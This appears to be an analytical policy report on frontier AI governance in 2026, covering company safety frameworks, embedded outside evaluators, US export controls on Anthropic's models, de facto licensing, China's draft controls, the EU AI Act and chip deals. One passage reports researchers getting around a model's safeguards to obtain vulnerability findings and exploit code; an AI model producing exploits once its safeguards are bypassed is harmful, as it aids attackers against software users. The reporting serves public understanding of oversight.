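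Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer gives a fixed list of controls for future capability levels. It names four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in sensitive roles that could commit sabotage, and automated research. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report with its evidence, its safeguards, and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 because of its cyber capabilities, but that decision did not depend on a threshold in the policy, since none of the four concerns cyberattacks.

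| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks covered** | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Chemical and biological, sabotage by AI, automated research |
| **Who decides** | Company leadership, after advice from an internal safety group | An unnamed "governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
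| **Effect of rivals' conduct** | May lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones, but must stay more protective than the rival | May count what rival models already make possible when judging the added risk | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| **Review** | Periodically, or after significant new information | At least once a year | No fixed interval; the board approves changes |

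The third row matters most for the whole system because each company has reserved some freedom to respond to weaker safeguards elsewhere. A single developer with poor safeguards can therefore lead the others to loosen their rules, even if every company follows its own policy.

### How the rules change

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs its safety policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. Anthropic then publishes the new text with a record of the changes. The new version can take effect the day it is published.

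Anthropic amended its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and five of the nine versions date from 2026. Many of the amendments made the policy clearer or stricter. In April 2026, for example, the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

Other amendments brought a rule closer to what the company was already doing. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days past a three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval to six months so that its teams would not have to rush. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed their security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that weapons misuse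 was more likely to come from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards than from a few employees stealing the model.

These explanations are plausible, and none of the changes was secret. But the company that has to follow a rule also decides whether it is too strict, and tends to conclude that it is just when the rule becomes hard to follow.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

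The largest amendment came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was well short of the next threshold, or if the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up test had shown that they were enough.

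The third version of Anthropic's safety policy separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The industry-wide measures are more demanding, and Anthropic no longer commits to taking them alone.

Anthropic gave three reasons: its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had moved more slowly than it expected, and politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Biological risk was one example of the ambiguity. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick knowledge tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

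The third reason was that no company could meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

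All three stem from the problem in the two-state game. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research at the frontier. It acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy.

Some critics object that Anthropic replaced an unconditional promise with a conditional one. If it had always meant to pause only if others did, it could have said so in 2023. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) named Judea Pearl and Steven Pinker among the signatories. The Seoul commitments also support the critics' case, because their promise not to develop or deploy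 a model with intolerable risks made no exception for competition.

RAND's finding supports Anthropic on security, but it does not show that a pause is impossible, since any company can stop training a model without a government's help. A company that did so would lose money and influence, which is why the promise mattered. But Anthropic is right that the world gains little if one developer stops and a less careful one reaches the same capability a few months later. The disagreement is largely about how close the competitors are and how carefully they would behave, and the public has little evidence on either.

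Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has developed or will soon develop a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can contain the risk, and it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither situation covers a close race with a careless competitor, where Anthropic would lose the most by pausing and where a pause is perhaps most needed. In that case, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing, but it does not promise to.

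A model counts as highly capable when it crosses the threshold for automated research. This can happen if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in its amended S-1, a filing for investors, that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. One of its commitments depends on a clear lead, which Anthropic would find hard to show with OpenAI and Google also at the frontier. The other requires strong evidence about every competitor. Anthropic therefore appears to have reached its most serious threshold without any duty to pause.

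If a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold and leaves out information that outside researchers would need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks, the chief executive, the board and the Trust must all approve the report. Anthropic also plans to log all its critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for sabotage by employees or models. These measures will make dangerous decisions easier to notice, but most do not prevent them.

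### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave more outsiders access in autumn 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

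OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to carry out embedded assessments. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has access** | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
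| **Extent** | Similar to an employee's | An agreed scope for each organisation |
| **Company's control over reports** | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redaction of confidential information, requests for delay |

Having an outside evaluator work inside a company for months improves on company self-reporting, because the evaluator can compare a safety report with internal data and ask staff how they reached a decision. A tester who receives a finished model for a week can do neither. METR works at both companies and could notice if they used the same word for different practices, though its confidentiality duties may keep it from saying so.

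On 5 November, METR published its first findings on the pace of research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, publicly correcting the company on the question that its policy treats as most serious. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold, though the timing does not prove that METR changed the company's mind.

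In the same assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it thought publication could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers had to trust METR's judgement about data they could not see, and even a redaction that looks narrow can remove the strongest evidence.

Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and can only report what they find. Anthropic's policy gives its outside reviewers no vote on whether to develop or release a model, though it does bar reviewers who have a financial stake in the company. It also requires a separate review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its own procedures, but that review does not assess whether the resulting decisions were sound.

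Foreign governments benefit indirectly from the new arrangements because they can read the public reports, but they cannot send their own staff or ask METR to investigate a risk that matters to them.

### When the government disagrees

Companies also set rules on how customers may use their models, and one of Anthropic's led to a conflict with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep suppliers that threaten national security out of defence work.

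Federal courts have disagreed about whether the government could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The two designations rest on different laws, so the second ruling did not simply overturn the first. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

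The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. But safety frameworks depend on the same ability. To monitor use, update filters or withdraw access to a dangerous model, a developer has to keep some control over the model after a customer starts using it. A military customer can reasonably object that a supplier could use that control to interfere with an operation. If other courts follow the majority, though, companies that sell to the government may decide it is safer to keep less control.

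A company's rule therefore lasts only as long as its home government tolerates it. Anthropic could refuse and sue, but the government could penalize it for refusing. Company rules can also leave some people unprotected. The limit on surveillance that Anthropic wanted covered Americans, but people elsewhere had no comparable assurance in the dispute, even though military and intelligence agencies also conduct foreign surveillance.

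### Expertise, speed and the missing public

There is a good case for leaving much of the technical work to companies, which know their models best and can change a test within days of learning that it no longer works. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many legal thresholds are based on the characteristics of models and missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from later stages of training. Ball estimates that algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year and that, with falling hardware costs, a capability that is expensive today will be roughly ten times cheaper within 12 months. An international treaty that listed specific tests would probably be out of date before it entered into force.

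Ball proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private bodies that would certify developers, rather than leaving companies to supervise themselves. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies would supply speed and expertise, and the government could act if they competed by lowering their standards. Anthropic also writes that third parties should ideally govern all relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. It wants countries to harmonise their rules so that they do not compete to have the weakest.

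Expertise also does not settle how much risk is acceptable. A biologist can estimate how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but whether the model's benefits justify that risk is a political question. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision, and at OpenAI company leaders make it. Google writes that it balances safety with innovation, and that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Yet the severe harms these policies cover, such as a pandemic or attacks on critical systems, could reach people in countries where the company has no office and whose governments have no influence over it.

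The companies also choose which harms their policies cover. One analyst scored 21 governance instruments, among them the EU's AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and the three companies' frameworks, on how well they covered 29 kinds of risk. Scores ran from zero (the risk is not mentioned) to three (there are provisions and some means of enforcing them), and the average was 0.64. On keeping AI systems under control, Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 and the AI Act 1.3. On economic risks, Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind's 0. None of the voluntary instruments scored a three on any risk, because none had a means of enforcement.

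These scores are one person's reading of the texts, and they predate several of the 2026 amendments. They also penalise companies for leaving out risks their frameworks were not meant to cover. Even so, the pattern makes sense. Companies have written detailed rules about the technical dangers they study, and almost nothing about job losses or their own concentrated control of the industry. People in countries without a frontier developer may well care more about these last two risks, but they have no way to add them to the frameworks.

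California, New York and the EU have started to turn the frameworks into law by requiring developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic counts this as a success of its policy. The laws give people in these places some influence through their legislators, but companies still decide most of what their frameworks say. A government with a small market has little chance of imposing even a publication requirement. If it bans a model, its citizens lose access, while the developer can keep training the model and selling it elsewhere.

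## National control over the release and export of AI models

The United States has far more power over frontier AI than a government with a small market, because an order from Washington to one American developer can change what people in every other country can use. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic such an order, and within hours the company switched off its two newest models for everyone. Chinese and European Union laws also reach beyond their borders. China can restrict the technology its companies export, and the EU can set conditions for selling in its market.

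### From a voluntary framework to an order

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April prompted the White House to act. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government those models and work with it to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

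Under the order, the government would have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, but the White House cut this after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). One clause states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

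Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June, before the framework existed. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

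*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) sets out the government's and Anthropic's conflicting accounts of how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that export controls were a last resort. Anthropic called the technique narrow and the flaws minor. It later tested other models, and all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government published no evidence against it. If the result is right, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers.

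Other explanations for the order are less technical. The Council on Foreign Relations reports a claim that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. Others saw the order as part of the dispute over military use of Claude. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber capabilities, which is hard to explain if those capabilities were the only concern.

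The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes' notice, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could in principle have kept their access, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

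The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations and their foreign employees. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity to the government. It had also agreed to cooperate on protocols for its future models, although the dispute was over one weakness in one model. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

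### Is using a model an export?

Export law traditionally covers goods, software and technical information that leave a country. A person in Paris who uses Fable receives an answer to a prompt, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department's authority over that person depends on whether the exchange counts as an export.

The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It normally puts an item on a public list, and companies then need a licence to export it. To act faster, it can send a single company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a specified kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or consultation. Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein says it had never used export controls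 to restrict access to an AI model.

Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, Commerce relied on two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Commerce applied the order to nationals of every country and identified no military-intelligence use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

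Commerce also needed the "deemed export" rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users see neither its weights nor its code, and Commerce stated in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations.

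The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access could therefore amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it.

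Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, thought the legal basis was plausible. One possibility was that some of a model's answers count as controlled technology, if they contain information needed to develop or use tools for cyberattacks. But the letter restricts the two models as a whole and mentions no particular kinds of answer. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered it. Commerce therefore seems to have had a fairly strong case for applying the restrictions to Anthropic employees who handle the weights, and a weak one for applying them to ordinary users. Anthropic still complied for both groups on the first evening.

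Companies have few ways to challenge such an order. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had imposed the requirement. The 2018 statute exempts export-control decisions from the general law under which courts review government agencies, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a model is not a release of technology. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

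Executive Order 14409 has a similar gap, since one clause rules out any right that a company or person could enforce against the government. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking.

### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

On 26 June, with Fable still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described this as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. OpenAI also said that such a process should not become the "long-term default" and that it was working with officials on a repeatable one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model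 under restrictions* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch in early July, and OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July.

Under de facto licensing, companies in practice need government approval before they release a model, though no statute requires it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that no single step by the administration created such a system, but that the steps together did, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its partners.

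The Trump administration decided which companies and organisations could use the latest AI models, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The White House disputes this. According to the same report, an official told CNBC that it does not approve releases by private companies.

Both accounts can be partly true. Even if the government issues no formal approvals, a developer may wait for a signal because it could lose its main product overnight if it ignored a request. For the developer, this is much like needing a licence, except that a real licensing system would normally provide published criteria, a deadline and a written decision the applicant could contest.

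Officials completed the framework in early August and described it to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies at the White House. They did not plan to publish it, according to an Axios report quoted by Techdirt, and the tests are classified. More than two months later, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who can see it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

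The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) partly answers the last of Conner's questions. It includes results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so at least one ally still gets early access. It remains unclear whether other governments could get it, and on what terms.

Secrecy about the tests is easier to justify than secrecy about the review procedure. A published cyber benchmark could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it. Publishing the rules on who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can object would not help attackers. Conner gives a hypothetical example in which a president uses a secret system to delay one company's model while letting a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested, release its own. Without a public record, outsiders could not tell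 such a decision from a genuine security judgement.

### What allies and customers lost

After weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost that access within days. The order also shut out security specialists in allied countries who could have used the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. At the G7 summit that month, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Chatham House expects the scheme to increase fears of a security gap between the countries inside it and the rest.

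Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and cited that power in arguing for European AI sovereignty. The controls also undercut the administration's export policy, which offers allies packages of American infrastructure, tools and models. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) predicted that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American systems if they thought Washington could disable them. The prediction is reasonable, but it came four days after the order, and nobody has shown that customers left in large numbers.

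Governments elsewhere learned from the June episode that neither a contract with an American developer nor an alliance with the United States guarantees supply. A bank or ministry that builds a service on one American model now has good reason to keep a second supplier ready, and some of the cheapest are Chinese.

### Glasswing and staged release

Before June, developers chose the early users of their models. In a staged release, a company first gives a powerful model to people who can use it to find and repair flaws in important software, so that they have a head start on attackers. The company opens access more widely once the most dangerous flaws are repaired or its safeguards are strong enough.

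Anthropic's programme for this is Project Glasswing, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, and CNBC reported that both companies often included major business customers. Starting with large technology firms makes good sense for security, because repairing their software protects many people. But these firms also get early use of a commercially valuable product, and the developer has a financial interest in keeping them happy.

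Amazon's position shows how closely these interests overlap. It is a Glasswing partner, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power. Its researchers also wrote the report that led to the export controls, and it is now helping Anthropic draft an industry scale for rating methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. The scale would score each method on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the technique Amazon's researchers reported would score very low on added capability.

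The EU had no access to Mythos through Glasswing for about two months, although European hospitals, banks and power companies run much of the same software as American ones. Lutnick's list of 26 June then left out every foreign organisation. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to its international partners, so foreign applicants now needed the government's approval as well as the company's.

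The programme has been much better at finding flaws than at getting them fixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, about 4% had been fixed.

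VulnCheck's review was critical, and the ledger may not yet list every repair. A raw count also gives trivial and dangerous bugs equal weight. Still, the gap is probably too large for slow record-keeping to explain all of it. A model can search for flaws around the clock, but maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to confirm each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and persuade users to install it. If most of the flaws are still open when attackers get a comparable model, the head start will have done little for defenders beyond identifying the flaws.

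The June order at least addressed the right problem by creating a clearinghouse to check reported flaws and prioritise repairs. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July, and developers and software companies take part voluntarily.

### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government has some control over which AI services reach the public in China. Since August 2023, it has required developers of chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. These rules do not apply to services offered only abroad.

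On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

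The draft already affects companies, which must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The US Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export, whereas the Chinese draft leaves remote use alone and focuses on the technology itself. China's approach is closer to the traditional idea of an export and would disrupt foreign customers less. A company in Brazil that uses a Chinese model through an app would notice no change, but a Chinese developer wanting to install an unpublished model in a Brazilian data centre could need permission.

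The simplified licensing of open-source exports may matter more in the long run. Chinese developers have published many of the best open-weight models, and even a light licence requirement would give Beijing a chance to stop the next one. China has used this kind of list strategically before, when it restricted exports of recommendation algorithms in August 2020 and gained a say in any sale of TikTok's American business.

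American controls are much weaker for models that anyone can download. LawAI explains in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* that export regulations generally do not cover published software. The new framework also excludes open models, and it relies on cooperation from developers, which Washington cannot expect from Chinese laboratories. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

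### The EU's reach through its market

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU and document how it built the model. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks identified, and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the EU market.

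The EU's powers to keep a model out would not have helped Europeans in June, because they do not let the EU make an American company supply one.

The "Brussels Effect" is the idea that EU rules spread beyond Europe. This can happen because companies find it simpler to follow one strict rule everywhere, or because other governments copy the law. These two routes are not equally likely to spread the EU's AI rules.

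Companies have some reason to follow the EU's rules everywhere, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole world and a risk assessment done for the EU covers the same model elsewhere. According to a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson and colleagues, most of the major developers agreed to adhere to the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act. But Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and companies can also delay a product in Europe or offer a different version there. Some of the EU's apparent influence on developers may also be developers' influence on the EU, since leading companies had published safety frameworks before the EU required anything similar.

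Evidence that governments copy the EU AI Act is weaker. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets stricter duties for higher-risk uses and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative, as the EU does. But its maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with a similar risk-based structure in December 2024. Neither case shows that a government has adopted the EU's requirements for frontier developers with comparable penalties, which is consistent with Wilkinson and colleagues' doubts about the Act's influence abroad.

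| | United States | China's draft | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of its reach** | The developers are American | The technology comes from China | Developers want to sell in the EU |
| **Use over the internet** | Covered by the 12 June order | Not covered | Covered if the developer offers the model in the EU |
| **Open-weight models** | Left out of the framework | Exempt if already public; simplified licensing for new exports | Covered, with lighter duties unless they pose systemic risk |
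| **Are the rules public?** | The executive order is, the framework is not | Yes, in draft | Yes |

### Force without a fixed procedure

So far, only national governments have made a frontier developer do something it did not want to do. Commerce did so with one letter in one evening, whereas the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call depend on companies keeping their word. A government can also use secret intelligence about attackers that no company or UN panel has, and it can act faster than diplomats can arrange a meeting. Even strong critics of the June action accept that such a power should exist. Conner thinks the executive branch may need to restrict a dangerous model, and Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

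Anthropic objected to how the government used its power over model releases, arguing that if every narrow way around a model's safeguards justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees that no developer can currently make a model impossible to misuse. If the government cannot apply that standard to everyone, it has to choose when to apply it, and in June it gave Anthropic no detailed reasons for its choice.

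The ability to reverse the controls is partly an advantage. Commerce lifted them after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and permanent controls would have kept a useful model offline for no benefit. But Lutnick's letter allows the controls to return if "circumstances change", which makes it hard for a foreign hospital or a software company to plan.

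Chatham House points out that even a well-run check just before release does nothing to slow the development of more powerful models, because the developer has already trained the model and can keep using it internally. Restrictions on foreign access can also exclude the safety institutes of allied governments, whose tests would help everyone judge the risk.

Rozenshtein and Conner both want Congress to set standards and a defined process, and Conner also wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. These changes would make American control much more predictable. But the test would still be American national security, and a European government that lost access to a model would depend on the US government to restore it.

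## Chip sales and infrastructure deals between governments

Export law fits AI chips much better than it fits the use of a model, because a chip is a physical product and the US government can require a licence before its maker ships it to a buyer. Since October 2022 the government has used that power to limit China's access to compute. Under President Trump it has also used chips to attract investment and raise revenue.

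### Why chips are a point of control

The supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies besides TSMC and ASML. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make almost all the fast memory the chips need. A government with authority over any of these companies can restrict the supply.

Officials can also count chips, but not copies of a model's weights. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, a large building and as much electricity as a town uses, so a developer cannot easily disguise the purchase.

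Many Nvidia chips reach foreign buyers without entering the United States. American law covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, sorts chips by "total processing performance". This is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800.

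Control is strongest before delivery. Once a server is running in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi, the seller cannot easily get it back, and it may stay useful for years. A licence covers where a chip goes, but its user can be in another country.

### From three tiers to separate deals

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies were in the top tier and could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and could buy almost none. Most countries fell in between and faced a cap of about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. A government could double its cap by signing a technology security agreement with Washington, and trusted companies could apply for larger allowances of their own.

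The tiers were crude. Leicht notes that they divided European Union members between the top two, and thinks India should have contested its place in the middle tier. But a ministry in Warsaw or New Delhi could work out from the rule how many chips its country could import and what would raise that number.

Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but did not fully define one. The rule formally remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty over which parts of it still applied.

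BIS formally rescinded most of it, including its controls on model weights, on 19 November 2026. The rescinding rule also restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the Gulf states, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would divert chips. In the meantime, the terms on which many countries could get large numbers of chips had come to depend on separate negotiations with Washington.

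### An Emirati deal and a British one

Trump announced an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates during his Gulf tour in May 2025. That September, during his state visit to Britain, the US and British governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology.

| | United Arab Emirates | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips or money** | Up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, according to press reports; Emirati investment in American data centres | Joint research programmes; companies separately pledged £31 billion |
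| **Security conditions** | Protection against diversion, alignment with US security rules, screening of customers | Cooperation on research security and secure infrastructure |
| **Safety conditions** | None in the published terms | Cooperation between the two governments' AI institutes on testing |
| **Enforcement** | Washington can refuse or restrict each export licence | None beyond ending the cooperation |
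| **Legal force** | A political framework, with binding conditions in the licences | A memorandum that creates no legal obligations |

The Emirati deal centres on a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and American companies are to run much of the computing. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a fifth of the annual chip quota would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country. In return, the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own.

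The two governments announced these terms in statements and fact sheets that leave out most of what a customer or a neighbouring state would want to know, such as how many diverted chips would count as a breach and whether the UAE could contest a refusal.

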